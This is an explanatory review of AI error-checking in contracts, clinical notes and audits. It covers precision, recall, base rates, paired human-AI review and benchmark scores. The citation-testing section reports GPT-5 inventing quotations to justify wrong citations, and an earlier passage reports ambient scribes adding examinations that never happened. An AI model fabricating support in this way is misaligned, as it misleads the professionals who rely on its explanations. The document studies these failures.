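# AI review of contracts, clinical notes and audits: how often a single wrong detail is missed

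## The task, the terms and the arithmetic of rare errors

Document review means checking a document for mistakes before someone signs it, files it or acts on it. Lawyers review contracts, clinicians review medical notes, and accountants and auditors review financial statements. AI systems now do part of this reviewing and a growing part of the writing. Most of them are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to interpret and produce text. The documents under review are almost entirely correct, but even one wrong detail, such as a party's name, a dose or a total, can cause serious harm.

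A contract in the US lawsuit Fetch Interactive Television v. Touchstream Technologies gave a party "fifteen (30)" days to fix a breach. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a test of how well language models spot contract errors, uses it as an example of ambiguity. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of three commercial ambient scribes (software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note) added physical examinations to the notes of telephone consultations. A set of accounts can add up to the cent while leaving out one supplier's unpaid invoice.

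A *wrong detail* is a single error in an otherwise correct document. An *AI checker* reads a document and reports suspected errors. An *AI drafter* writes a document that someone else must check. The *human reviewer* checks the document, or the AI's output, before anyone uses it.

### Four kinds of wrong detail

Wrong details differ in what a checker has to hold next to the document in order to see them.

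Some documents contradict themselves. "Fifteen (30)" does so within a single phrase, but usually many pages separate the conflicting statements. *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (2025) describes ContractCheck, a program that tests whether the clauses of a contract can all hold at once. In the trial contract, the seller owned 100% of a company's shares, but a warranty altered for the test put the figure at 90%. ContractCheck caught that and the other contradictions its developers had planted. A checker can find this kind of error from the document alone, but it needs the whole document and has to connect a line on page 3 with a line on page 40. Lawyers look largely for such errors in their last check before signing, which they call scrubbing. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of large AI models, includes a test modelled on scrubbing, with categories such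 as capitalised terms that the contract never defines and references to the wrong party. The contract alone cannot show which of two conflicting statements is true, so someone has to check the share register to learn whether the seller owns 90% or 100%.

The telephone examination, by contrast, contradicts nothing else in the note, so a checker can catch it only by comparing the note with the recording. Auditors have long distinguished between checking a document's internal consistency and checking it against its source. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the rule on audit evidence from the board that oversees auditors of US public companies, separates recalculation, which checks arithmetic, from inspection, which examines records. A column of figures can pass recalculation even if it includes a mistyped invoice. Because a comparison is only as reliable as its source, the rule also ranks original documents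 above copies and scans.

Other details are consistent with the rest of the document and with everything the client supplied, but contradict the law, medical knowledge or accounting rules. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a test built on financial documents, includes a contract that defines "basic medical insurance" by reference to China's regulations on government investment, when the definition is in the Social Insurance Law. A checker needs current outside knowledge to catch this error.

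*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) shows how much that last condition matters. The researchers asked four language models to check answers that cited internet technical standards, some of which newer standards had replaced. With a correct record of replacements, the models caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then deleted half the links from the record, so that it listed those replaced standards as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught only 1 of the 24 affected citations with this incomplete record, compared with 23 when it had no record and saw only the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new standards. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9. Warning the models that the record might be incomplete restored most of the lost catches for three of the four, but also brought back false alarms.

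The remaining errors are omissions, such as the missing invoice. An omission leaves no suspicious wording, so a checker needs a list from another source of what should be there, such as the facts a patient mentioned, the clauses that similar deals normally contain, or the bills that arrived after the year's end. The PCAOB rule treats existence and completeness as separate claims, and auditors test them in opposite directions. They check that a recorded sale happened by starting from the accounts and looking for evidence. Reading the accounts more carefully would not reveal a missing debt, so they look for one by starting from the evidence and checking whether the debt appears in the accounts.

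Language models have had particular trouble noticing omissions. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original text and a copy with pieces deleted, and asked what was missing. The models of the time did poorly, though a simple comparison program can solve the task. Fox and colleagues found that AI checkers performed near chance at detecting omissions from clinical notes, and did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript. Omissions are also too common to ignore. In two experiments described in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), omissions made up 31% and 53% of the mistakes people made while building spreadsheets.

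The four kinds of error can overlap. One example in the financial-document test gives the planned duration of a drinking-water project as 180 hours, where the correct text has 180 calendar days. An engineer would spot the error from general knowledge, a clerk from the project file, and a careful reader perhaps from a completion date on another page. The kind of error depends on the comparison that exposes it, so the material a checker is given to read limits which errors it can catch.

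### Who drafts and who checks

When an AI drafts and a person checks, as with ambient scribes, most of the errors to look for are the AI's. The reviewer has to compare the whole draft with a source, which in a busy clinic is often their own memory of the visit, and any error they miss goes into the record.

In contract scrubbing, by contrast, the AI usually checks a person's draft. A lawyer writes the agreement, the software returns a list of suspected errors, and the lawyer, who already knows the document, works through the list. A false alarm takes up a minute or two of the lawyer's time. Any error the software misses is one the lawyer had missed as well.

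When there are too many items for people to read, as with benefit claims or a company's transactions, an AI flags some and a person reviews only those. Errors the AI doesn't flag are missed, and reviewers miss some of the errors it does flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates such a system for SNAP, the US food-aid programme. Its central assumption is that the AI flags 80% of detectable errors and reviewers correct 80% of those, so 64% of detectable errors are corrected. When the simulation added ordinary review of unflagged cases, 25 jurisdictions reached their target error rate, even with an AI that detected only 60% of detectable errors. When reviewers checked only flagged cases, 21 reached it, even with an AI that detected every detectable error. These results are simulated, but they suggest that reviewing some unflagged cases can help more than improving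 the AI's detection.

### Recall, precision and the base rate

Four measures recur in all of this.

- *Recall* is the share of real errors that a checker finds. The miss rate is one minus recall.
- The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct items that the checker flags as wrong.
- *Precision* is the share of its flags that point at real errors.
- The *base rate* is the share of items that are wrong before anyone checks.

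Medical statisticians call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value", and their "specificity" is one minus the false alarm rate.

Recall and precision can differ widely. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports on an AI checker for published AI research papers. Human researchers checked 316 of its flags and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. When the team deliberately put 90 errors into papers, the checker found 60% of them, so its recall on those errors was much lower than its precision. Anyone can estimate precision by checking the flags, but estimating recall requires knowing about the errors that nobody flagged. Most of the evidence on AI checkers therefore comes from *planted errors*, which testers put into a document so that they know what a checker should find.

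Suppose a checker reviews 10,000 items, each of which might be a clause, a dose or a ledger entry, and 1% of them are wrong. An AI checker with 95% recall and a 4% false alarm rate finds 95 of the 100 wrong items and misses 5. It also flags 4% of the 9,900 correct items, which is 396. The human reviewer therefore receives 491 flags, of which 95, about 19%, mark real errors.

The low precision comes from the rarity of errors, not from a fault in the checker. Correct items outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. At a base rate of 10%, the same checker's precision would be 73%, and at 0.1% it would be about 2%. Testers often use sets in which half the items are wrong, and on those its precision would be 96%. A law firm that read "96%" in a product brochure would therefore get much lower precision on its own well-drafted contracts, even if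 the brochure reported the test result accurately.

The relation is easiest to see in odds:

odds that a flag is right = odds that an item is wrong × (recall ÷ false alarm rate)

When 1% of items are wrong, the odds that a given item is wrong are 1 to 99. The checker catches 95% of wrong items and falsely flags 4% of correct ones, so a flag multiplies those odds by 95 ÷ 4, or about 24. That gives roughly 24 correct flags for every 99 false alarms. For half the flags to be correct at the same base rate, the multiplier would have to be 99, which at 95% recall requires a false alarm rate just under 1%. Only cutting false alarms can achieve this, because recall has almost no room left to rise.

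*HALLMARK* (2026) applies this calculation to language models that look for invented references in academic papers. At a base rate of 2%, only 4.0% of the flags from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, would be right, which implies that its recall was only about twice its false alarm rate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash found fewer of the invented references, but 9.3% of its flags would be right because it raised far fewer false alarms. Newer models do better on some tasks, but in *MedPhysBench*, Nusrat (2026) still puts the share of correct flags at 9% or less for seven of twelve models checking medical physics results at a 1% error rate.

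The 5 missed errors are among the 9,509 unflagged items. The usual way to estimate how many errors were missed is an *elusion test*, in which someone checks a random sample of the unflagged items. But a sample of 1,000 would more often than not contain none of the five. By the statisticians' rule of three, a reviewer would have to check about 5,700 unflagged items and find no errors to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate among all unflagged items is no higher than the true rate of 5 in 9,509.

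Length makes everything worse. Take a contract with 500 details that could be wrong, and a checker with a false alarm rate of 1% per detail. The chance that a flawless contract passes without a flag is 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times, or 0.7%. The other 99.3% of flawless contracts draw at least one flag, and the average is five. To let nine clean contracts in ten through untouched, the checker would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 4,700. (This treats false alarms as independent. In practice they probably cluster, since an odd but correct phrase in a template will trip the software every time, so the true share of clean contracts that pass is likely to be somewhat higher.)

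A reader learns very little from a verdict that a long document "contains an error" or "does not". Such verdicts also make a checker easy to overrate. If a tester counts a success whenever the software flags a flawed contract, software that raises five false alarms and misses the real error still gets credit. Shah and colleagues avoided this by counting a catch only when the model identified the right document and gave the right reason.

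### Telling right from wrong, and readiness to flag

A checker can achieve perfect recall by flagging every line, just as it can avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing. Recall therefore depends both on how well the checker distinguishes errors from correct text and on how readily it flags anything. Signal detection theory, which grew out of early work on radar, separates these two factors.

In a simple model, the checker gives every detail a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. Wrong details score higher than correct ones on average, but the two groups overlap. The distance between the groups measures the checker's ability to tell right from wrong, and the threshold determines how readily it flags. Moving the threshold trades misses against false alarms without changing that ability. The table shows the checker from the worked example at four thresholds, on the simplifying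 assumption that both groups of scores follow bell curves of the same width.

| False alarm rate | Recall | Errors found (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.5% | 99 | 1,980 | 5% |
| 4% | 95% | 95 | 396 | 19% |
| 1% | 86% | 86 | 99 | 46% |
| 0.1% | 62% | 62 | 10 | 86% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise this one product as having 99% recall or 86% precision. Which row is best depends on how much harm a miss does and how much a reviewer's time costs, so a hospital pharmacy and a marketing department would presumably choose differently.

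Changing a language model's instructions can be enough to move its threshold for flagging errors. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) compared how models performed when the prompt stated the number of errors in a passage and when it did not. Given the number, GPT-5.4 improved its score for reporting the right number of errors from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for overlap with the actual corrections stayed at 0.20. The hint changed how many errors it flagged without making it better at locating them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did improve on the actual corrections, from 0.28 to 0.51.

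Testers can measure a checker's ability to tell documents with errors from those without, separately from its tendency to flag. Some report Youden's J, which is recall minus the false alarm rate, so a checker that flags everything scores zero. But J doesn't account for the base rate, so two checkers with the same J can differ widely in precision. At a base rate of 1%, a checker with 95% recall and 4% false alarms has 19% precision, while one with 91.1% recall and 0.1% false alarms has 90%, though J is 0.91 for both. The *paired test* is stricter. The checker judges two versions of a document, one with the error and one without, and succeeds only if it gets both right. Flagging everything scores zero and guessing at random scores 25%. Zhang and Beheshti (2026) applied this test to clinical notes in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*.

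### Two checkers

If one checker misses too many errors, the natural remedy is to add a second, and most workplaces already have both an AI and a person checking. Suppose the AI finds 60% of errors and the human reviewer finds 70%. The human figure is typical or slightly generous. Reviewers found an average of 60% of errors in nine spreadsheet-inspection experiments, according to *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, and *Thinking is Bad* (2008) says proofreaders catch about 70% of typos that make another real word, such as "love" for "live".

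The AI then misses 40% of errors and the human 30%. If their misses are independent, 0.40 × 0.30, or 12%, of errors get past both. That is a large improvement on the 30% the human missed when reviewing alone.

But suppose the reviewer reads less closely, knowing the software has already checked the document, and finds 30% of errors instead of 70%. Together they now miss 0.40 × 0.70, or 28%, only two percentage points less than the reviewer used to miss alone. If the reviewer's recall drops below 25%, the pair misses more than the reviewer did alone. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) presents a method for detecting this kind of harm, using 180 mammograms that 50 professionals had read both with and without computer support.

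The 12% figure also holds only if the reviewer recognises every real error that comes up, whoever noticed it. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) model software that marks suspicious features on mammograms, and treat noticing a feature and judging it as separate steps. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses one in ten of the real errors noticed, the joint miss rate rises from 12% to about 21%.

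Then there is independence itself. It is tempting to suppose that two checkers who work separately must fail independently. Strigini and colleagues explain why they need not. Some cases are harder than others, and often for both. The chance that both miss is

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(human misses) + covariance

where the covariance measures how far the cases that are hard for one are also hard for the other. Suppose half of all errors are easy, so that the AI misses 10% of them and the human 5%, and the other half are hard, with miss rates of 70% and 55%. The averages are 40% and 30%, just as before. But both miss 0.5% of the easy errors and 38.5% of the hard ones, which comes to 19.5% overall. The separate recall figures, which are all that a product sheet or a staff test would report, cannot distinguish this case from the one with 12%. With the same averages, the true figure could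 lie anywhere from zero, if the two never miss the same error, to 30%, if the AI misses everything the human misses.

In practice, inspectors overlook many of the same errors. In a spreadsheet experiment cited in *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), individuals found 63% of the errors and groups of three found 83%. Three inspectors whose misses were independent would have found 95%. The shortfall does not seem to come from people distracting one another in meetings, because *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) got nearly the same result, 81%, by pooling the separate finds of every possible trio.

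People and AI models make the same errors less often than two AI models do. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study concerned with legal evidence, four AI models and a group of human judges assessed 999 images for signs of AI generation. The models tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between them, while the correlation between the humans and any one model was 0.26 to 0.34. These figures come from images rather than contracts, and they combine misses with false alarms. But if the misses of the pair above had a correlation of 0.3, about 19% of errors would get past both reviewers. At 0.75, a typical value for two AI models, 29% would get past both, compared with 30% for the better reviewer alone. The correlation may also differ between misses and false alarms. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested two detectors of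 AI-written text and found that their false alarms were independent and their misses moderately correlated, at 0.27 on one standard test set.

Shared difficulty also affects where an improvement is worth making. In an example by Strigini and colleagues, which used invented but realistic numbers, readers aided by software missed 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the software's misses tenfold on the easy cases, which made up nine tenths of all cases, lowered this only to 18.7%, because readers mostly found those cancers anyway. The same cut on the hard cases lowered it to 17.1%.

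### Why the person's recall may fall

The drop from 70% to 30% in the example was an assumption, but it could result from what researchers call *automation complacency*, which means checking an automated system less carefully because it is usually right. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* finds that most definitions share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some standard requires, and performance fails as a result. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that clinicians are least likely to catch errors when the system is generally reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift.

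*Automation bias* means accepting an automated system's output despite evidence that it is wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it similarly. A doctor who remembers prescribing 5 mg, sees 50 mg in a scribe's note and decides that the note must be right shows automation bias. Skimming the note because the last two hundred were fine is complacency.

In practice, the two terms overlap. The formal definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring decisions, counts two mistakes as automation bias, following a system's wrong advice and overlooking a problem because the system did not point it out. The second is very hard to tell from complacency, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) proposed a single model for complacency and automation bias. The difference still matters for document review, because complacency lets errors through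 in text the AI did not flag, while automation bias can also introduce new ones. A reviewer who accepted all 491 flags in the worked example would correct 95 errors and could introduce errors into 396 correct details.

Checking less can be reasonable, however. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks AI drafts and wants to minimize the total time spent, including repairs and cleanup. The longer the worker looks, the more likely they are to find an error, but each extra minute helps less. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten minutes, and cleaning up after one that is missed takes ten hours. The worker should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% of drafts contain an error, but less than one minute if 1% do. Below roughly 0.85%, checking takes more time than it saves.

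Whether the AI drafter's error rate is 10% or 1%, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A better drafter saves the worker time but doesn't improve quality until it is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. This result depends on Lijo's assumption about how the chance of finding an error grows with time spent checking, and it holds only if the worker knows the true error rate. A worker who believes the rate is 1% when it is 10% spends about 12 fewer minutes on each draft but lets ten times as many errors through, and loses 33.5 minutes a draft once the time spent dealing with those errors is counted. A worker who overestimates the error rate by the same factor loses 7 minutes a draft.

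## Tests of AI on errors planted in contracts and other long documents

The AI checker in the worked example found 95% of errors. In tests on contracts and other long documents, the best language models have found about two thirds to three quarters of the errors that experts planted or marked. The share varies widely by type of document and type of error.

### The last reading before signing

Lawyers scrub a contract after the parties have settled the price and terms. Several people have usually edited the draft by then, so the lawyer looks for errors the editing left behind, such as a reference to a clause whose number has changed, a party name from the template, or a term renamed in most places but not all.

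In a hypothetical supply agreement, page 1 calls the seller "Supplier" and the buyer "Customer". On page 22, clause 14.2 allows the Customer to suspend deliveries if the Supplier fails to pay an invoice within 30 days. The drafter has swapped the parties, but the sentence is grammatical and both names are defined. To find the error, a checker has to compare clause 14.2 with the definitions and with the clauses that require the Supplier to deliver and the Customer to pay. It also has to rule out a clause under which the Supplier does pay invoices, perhaps for returned goods, because clause 14.2 might then be unusual but correct.

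In *ContractScrub*, Bang, Fielding and colleagues (2026) built the first test of language models on this work. According to *Thomson*, they took 44 agreements from CUAD, a public collection of 510 commercial contracts that companies had filed with the US securities regulator. Nine lawyers, each with at least eight years in practice, marked the contracts from scratch, recording the errors already there and inserting more so that every type would be common enough to measure.

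The test has 3,014 items in nine categories. About half (1,505) are the contract's defined terms, which the model has to list, rather than errors. The other 1,509 are errors of eight types. The most common are capitalised terms that the contract never defines (689) and defined terms that have lost their capitals (317), and another 130 are references to the wrong party. The model receives a whole contract and the name of one category, and returns each error with its location. In one example, clause 7(a)(i) refers to section 9.1 when it should refer to section 10.1, and the model has to supply both numbers. The contract determines the right answer because it sets its own numbering and can give an ordinary word a special meaning.

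The main score is recall, averaged so that each of the nine categories counts equally. The researchers put recall first because a lawyer can quickly dismiss a mistaken flag, whereas a missed error goes into the signed contract. That reasoning holds only if there are few false alarms. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, measured how many false alarms a search for high recall can produce. Tekin ran a small, older language model on 102 CUAD contracts to find passages on 41 subjects, such as governing law, and set its thresholds aiming to find 90% of those passages. The model found 82.2%, but it also returned 24,272 passages that matched nothing the lawyers had marked, about 238 per contract. At a minute each, a lawyer would need about four hours per contract to dismiss them. Some were overlapping versions of the same text, so a real product could shorten the list.

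### Scores on contract scrubbing

*Thomson*, published in August 2026, gives ContractScrub scores for twelve models. The table shows the scores for five of them next to their scores on US bar exam questions.

| Model | ContractScrub, average recall | Bar exam questions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 93.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.7% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6% | 95.9% |
| Thomson 1.0-Large | 56.3% | 90.8% |
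| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.1% | 90.3% |

Legal knowledge evidently helps little with this task. A model's size or price doesn't predict its score very well either, since Google's Gemma 4 31B, a small model that anyone can download, scored 54.8%, higher than Claude Sonnet 5. The scores may also slightly overstate how well the models find errors, because one of the nine categories only asks for a list of defined terms. If GPT-5.4 listed those perfectly, its average on the eight types of error would be 61%.

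Thomson Reuters, the legal publisher, has an interest in these results because it built the test and makes Thomson 1.0-Large. The papers on the test and the model share four authors. The report on the model lists ContractScrub among "independently developed public evaluations", although its appendix labels the test as internal. The company's model came fourth of the five above, so there is little sign that anyone biased the test in its favour. The model's improvement over Qwen3.5, the Chinese open-weight model it started from, which scores 40.9%, is harder to interpret because the people who chose its further training knew what the test measures.

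*ContractScrub* reported in its ICML 2026 conference abstract that only one model had exceeded 0.60, and in its version of 20 August that only one had reached 0.75. The latter is the highest published score, but neither abstract identifies the model. None of the twelve models in the Thomson report comes near 0.75, so the figure must come from another model or a different set-up. One candidate is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026 and the Thomson report does not include. All of these scores date from August 2026 or earlier, so they exclude every model released since.

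### One inconsistency in a long document

Contracts in ContractScrub contain an average of 34 marked errors each, counting every repeated use of an undefined term separately. The FIND test, introduced by Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2025) in *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, is closer to the search for a single wrong detail. Experts in each field inserted one inconsistency by hand into each long technical document. GPT-5, the best model in the original study, found 64% of the inconsistencies. *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?*, a later post by Kensho, the researchers' employer, adds results for newer models.

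| Type of document | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| US labour statistics reports | 87% | 92% |
| Companies' quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) | 73% | 84% |
| Credit analyses published before a bond sale | 67% | 83% |
| Books | 52% | 63% |
| Bond disclosures | 43% | 60% |
| Average | 64% | 76% |

GPT-5.5 missed a third fewer errors than GPT-5. GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap model, found 67% of errors on average, also more than the older, larger GPT-5. But the type of document mattered more than the model. GPT-5.5 found 60% of the errors in bond disclosures, while GPT-5 mini, which averaged 51% overall, found 80% of the errors in the labour statistics reports. A buyer who sees only an average could be badly wrong about how many errors a checker will find in a particular kind of document.

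The models also found errors that nobody had planted. When Lovering and colleagues ran GPT-5 on 50 research papers without adding any errors, it made 196 suggestions. The researchers judged 136 of them (69%) to be real inconsistencies that the papers' authors had missed, or nearly three per paper. Some of these errors are small. In one example they published, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged a paper that labelled one source "PG" in the tables for its test data and "PGS" in those for its development data, with different statistics and no definition of the second label. "PGS" stood for "Project Gutenberg Seen", meaning books that might already have been in the models' training data. Readers could not have worked that out from the paper, and it affects how far they should trust the numbers.

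Natural errors like these can make a test overcount false alarms. Suppose someone had planted one error in each of the 50 papers, and GPT-5 had found 32 of them (64%) as well as making its 196 other suggestions. Its precision would be 14% if the tester counted only the planted errors as correct, but 74% if the tester also counted the 136 natural errors. Contracts probably pose the same problem, since Stevenson (2026) says in *Introducing Proofread*, an announcement of a contract-checking product, that more than 60% of contracts filed with the US securities regulator contain drafting errors. The ContractScrub lawyers reduced the problem by marking existing errors as well as adding their own, but that takes many hours of expensive work per contract.

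### Errors written by language models

A cheaper method is to have language models plant the errors. *Better Call CLAUSE* describes 7,514 contracts altered this way, containing 23,955 errors, about three in each. The researchers instructed models to act as compliance officers or legal editors and rewrite passages in contracts from CUAD and from ContractNLI, another public collection. For each change, the model recorded the old wording, the new wording and the reason it was an error. A version of Gemini then compared the change with relevant law or related clauses, and the researchers discarded any change it did not rate as a strong contradiction. Three specialists in language processing, rather than lawyers, reviewed a sample and accepted 98.6% of it.

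The test covers five kinds of error (ambiguity, omission, misused terminology, faulty structure and inconsistency). Each can conflict with either the rest of the contract or the law, which makes ten categories. As an example of a costly omission, the researchers cite Perini v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino, in which a construction contract lacked a waiver of consequential damages and the contractor became liable for $14.5 million, more than twenty times its fee.

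In the simplest task, a model read either an altered or an original contract and answered yes or no to whether it contained any discrepancy. The researchers tested four models that are now old: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 90% to 96% of the altered contracts (its recall) in every category of the CUAD contracts, but its accuracy was only 47% to 50%, no better than chance. If altered and original contracts were equally common in the test, as the figures imply, it also flagged about 96% of the originals.

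On the same assumption, GPT-4o-mini flagged about half of the altered CUAD contracts but about 80% of the originals. An altered contract keeps nearly all of the original's text, including its flaws, so poor reading alone is unlikely to explain why the model flagged more of the originals. The two sets of files may have differed in some way unrelated to the planted errors.

This makes the comparison between categories less reliable than readers might assume from the decimal places. On the CUAD contracts, three of the four models did worst on faulty structure that conflicts with the law. Llama 3.3 recognised only 6.8% of those cases, compared with about 70% in each of the other categories. On the ContractNLI contracts, GPT-4o-mini and both versions of Gemini had more trouble with omissions that conflict with the law than with ambiguity, inconsistency or misused terminology.

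A harder task required the model to quote the faulty passage, explain what was wrong with it and, for legal errors, cite the law. This is closer to what a lawyer needs, because a lawyer told only that a 60-page contract contains an error still has to find it. Other language models graded the explanations. The scoring of locations was lenient, counting a quotation as correct if it shared even one sentence with the planted error. Even so, the models struggled more to justify errors than to detect them.

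### Whether a cited case supports the point

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, also tried having a language model write the errors, but gave up because the model kept altering unrelated text. Verma instead made a mechanical change to real legal citations. A US citation names a case and often a "pinpoint" page that should support the statement. A database can show within seconds whether the case exists, but checking the support is slow because someone has to read the page.

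Verma planted errors at three levels of difficulty. Easy errors replaced the cited case with an unrelated one. Medium errors replaced it with another case cited earlier in the same document, usually on a similar subject. Hard errors kept the right case and changed only the page. The model received the paragraph, with the citation marked, and the text of the cited page, or the full case if the citation gave no page. It then answered whether the citation supported the statement. The table gives results on court opinions for five of the fourteen model configurations.

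| Model | False alarm rate | Recall, wrong page | Recall, case from same document | Recall, unrelated case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 60.6% | 91.6% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 13.1% | 59.8% | 90.3% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.0% | 56.3% | 88.5% | 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7% | 44.3% | 93.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.1% | 36.5% | 81.2% | 99.2% |

The models missed many citations that gave the wrong page, although a test with only unrelated cases would have suggested that the problem was solved. GPT-4o, an old model, caught the most wrong pages, about 61%, but it also wrongly flagged a third of the correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught the fewest, but its flags were the most reliable. If one citation in 20 gave the wrong page, about a third of its flags would be right, compared with about one in twelve for GPT-4o.

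All fourteen configurations did better on legal briefs, where recall on wrong pages ranged from 52% to 83%. Verma guesses that briefs make narrower claims, so a wrong page stands out more. Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length before answering raised its recall on wrong pages from 48.5% to 59.8% on opinions and from 64% to 82% on briefs, and slightly reduced its false alarms.

In one passage where GPT-5 missed the error, a court quotes an earlier ruling on the principle that statements to investors "must be analyzed in context". Verma had changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which is about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something about context, in words that appear nowhere on it. Roughly two thirds of the GPT-5 misses that Verma examined came with an invented reason of this kind, which would reassure a lawyer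 who read the explanation instead of the page. When a missed citation included a direct quotation, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time, so a plain text search would have exposed the error.

Verma then tried a stricter prompt, which told the models to look for any quoted words on the cited page and gave an example of a wrong page from the right case. On court opinions, the share of wrong pages the models caught rose by 10 to 28 percentage points, but the false alarm rate also rose, by 1 to 25 points. Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more sceptical in general without making them more selective.

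With the stricter prompt, Youden's J (recall minus the false alarm rate) rose for thirteen of the fourteen configurations. Claude Opus 4.6's recall rose from 36.5% to 51.5%, while its false alarm rate rose from 4.1% to 5.1%. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false alarm rate tripled to 36.4%. However, the stricter prompt described the very error that Verma had planted, and a lawyer checking a real brief doesn't know in advance which error to describe.

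Some of the errors counted as missed may not be errors, because another page of the same ruling can happen to support the same point. Three legal analysts who judged a small sample without seeing the answers agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. True recall could therefore be somewhat higher than the table shows, though probably not by enough to close a gap of 40 points.

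### Planted errors and natural ones

Testers who plant errors in a document know the right answers, but they also choose which errors to include, how many to include and how well they blend in. A changed page number leaves no trace in the surrounding text, while an associate who renames a party in a hurry may leave several, such as a stray "its" where the rest of the clause has "their". These traces could make the error easier or harder to find, so a score on planted errors may be higher or lower than a score on natural ones.

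ContractScrub differs from an ordinary scrub in ways that probably help the models. Its lawyers added errors to balance the categories, so rare types are more common than in practice. The model is also told which type of error to look for, whereas a lawyer doing a final read has to look for every type at once. Because CUAD contracts are public, the originals may also be in a model's training data, which could help it detect changes. It would not have that help with a newly drafted contract.

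*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a report on a language model for Japanese law, offers more direct evidence that skill at spotting planted errors can fail to carry over to other kinds of review. The model's developers planted 26 types of one-sided terms, including unlimited liability for one party and payment periods longer than 60 days, in 322 sound clauses from government model contracts. They used the altered clauses as training material. Learning to spot the planted terms did not improve the model's reviews, as graded against checklists drawn from expert commentary. The experts cared about consequences for a startup, such as whether a clause would hinder a merger or a stock-market listing. All the open models and training methods the developers tried covered between 17% and 27% of the checklist points, compared with 47.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus. The gap is large, but the exact figures are uncertain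 because the test used only half of a set of twelve model contracts.

An alternative to planting errors is to collect ones that people made by accident. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) draws on reviewers' comments to collect 384 inconsistencies from 353 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The most common were conflicts between a figure and the text, or within a single figure, which a test that alters only words and numbers in running text would not include. But such a collection is also biased, because it includes only errors that some reader noticed. It leaves out the errors that people overlook, which an AI checker would be most useful for finding.

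Errors that nobody planted are easy to find even in the papers that describe these tests. *Better Call CLAUSE* reports that specialists reviewed 25% of the errors in its data set, but it gives the number reviewed as 13,275 of 23,955, which is more than half. The FIND abstract reports that GPT-5 found 64% of the inserted errors, and then that the best models miss "almost half". *PRISMM-Bench* describes 29 of its 353 papers as 7.6%, which is correct only as a share of its 384 inconsistencies. None of these slips affects a conclusion, and each may have an innocent explanation. But a checker would be right to flag them, and a test that treated the three papers as free of errors would count three false alarms.

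When a document contains few natural errors, almost all of a model's reports can be wrong. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) describes a search for inconsistencies in a long document of rules for an AI model's behaviour. One method gave a language model groups of related rules and asked it to report conflicts directly. The model reported 221, and the researchers confirmed 3, a precision of 1.4%. Two other methods gave the model access to the whole document, and all 25 of their reports were wrong. The model often noticed two passages that seemed to conflict but overlooked a nearby exception that reconciled them, much as a checker of the supply agreement might overlook the clause on returned goods.

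GPT-5's precision on the 50 research papers was 69%, about fifty times the precision in the rulebook study. The models and methods differed, and the researchers may have had different standards for what counted as a real inconsistency. But much of the gap is probably due to how common errors were, since the research papers had nearly three confirmed errors each, while the whole rulebook yielded only a handful. Recall for these naturally occurring errors can't be calculated from either study.

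## Tests of AI on errors planted in clinical notes

A wrong detail in a clinical note is often medically plausible, such as a diagnosis that fits most but not all of the findings. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first public collection of texts for testing whether AI can spot such errors. Each of the 3,848 texts is either correct or has exactly one wrong sentence, with an error in the diagnosis, the next step in managing the patient, the treatment, the drug, or the organism causing an infection.

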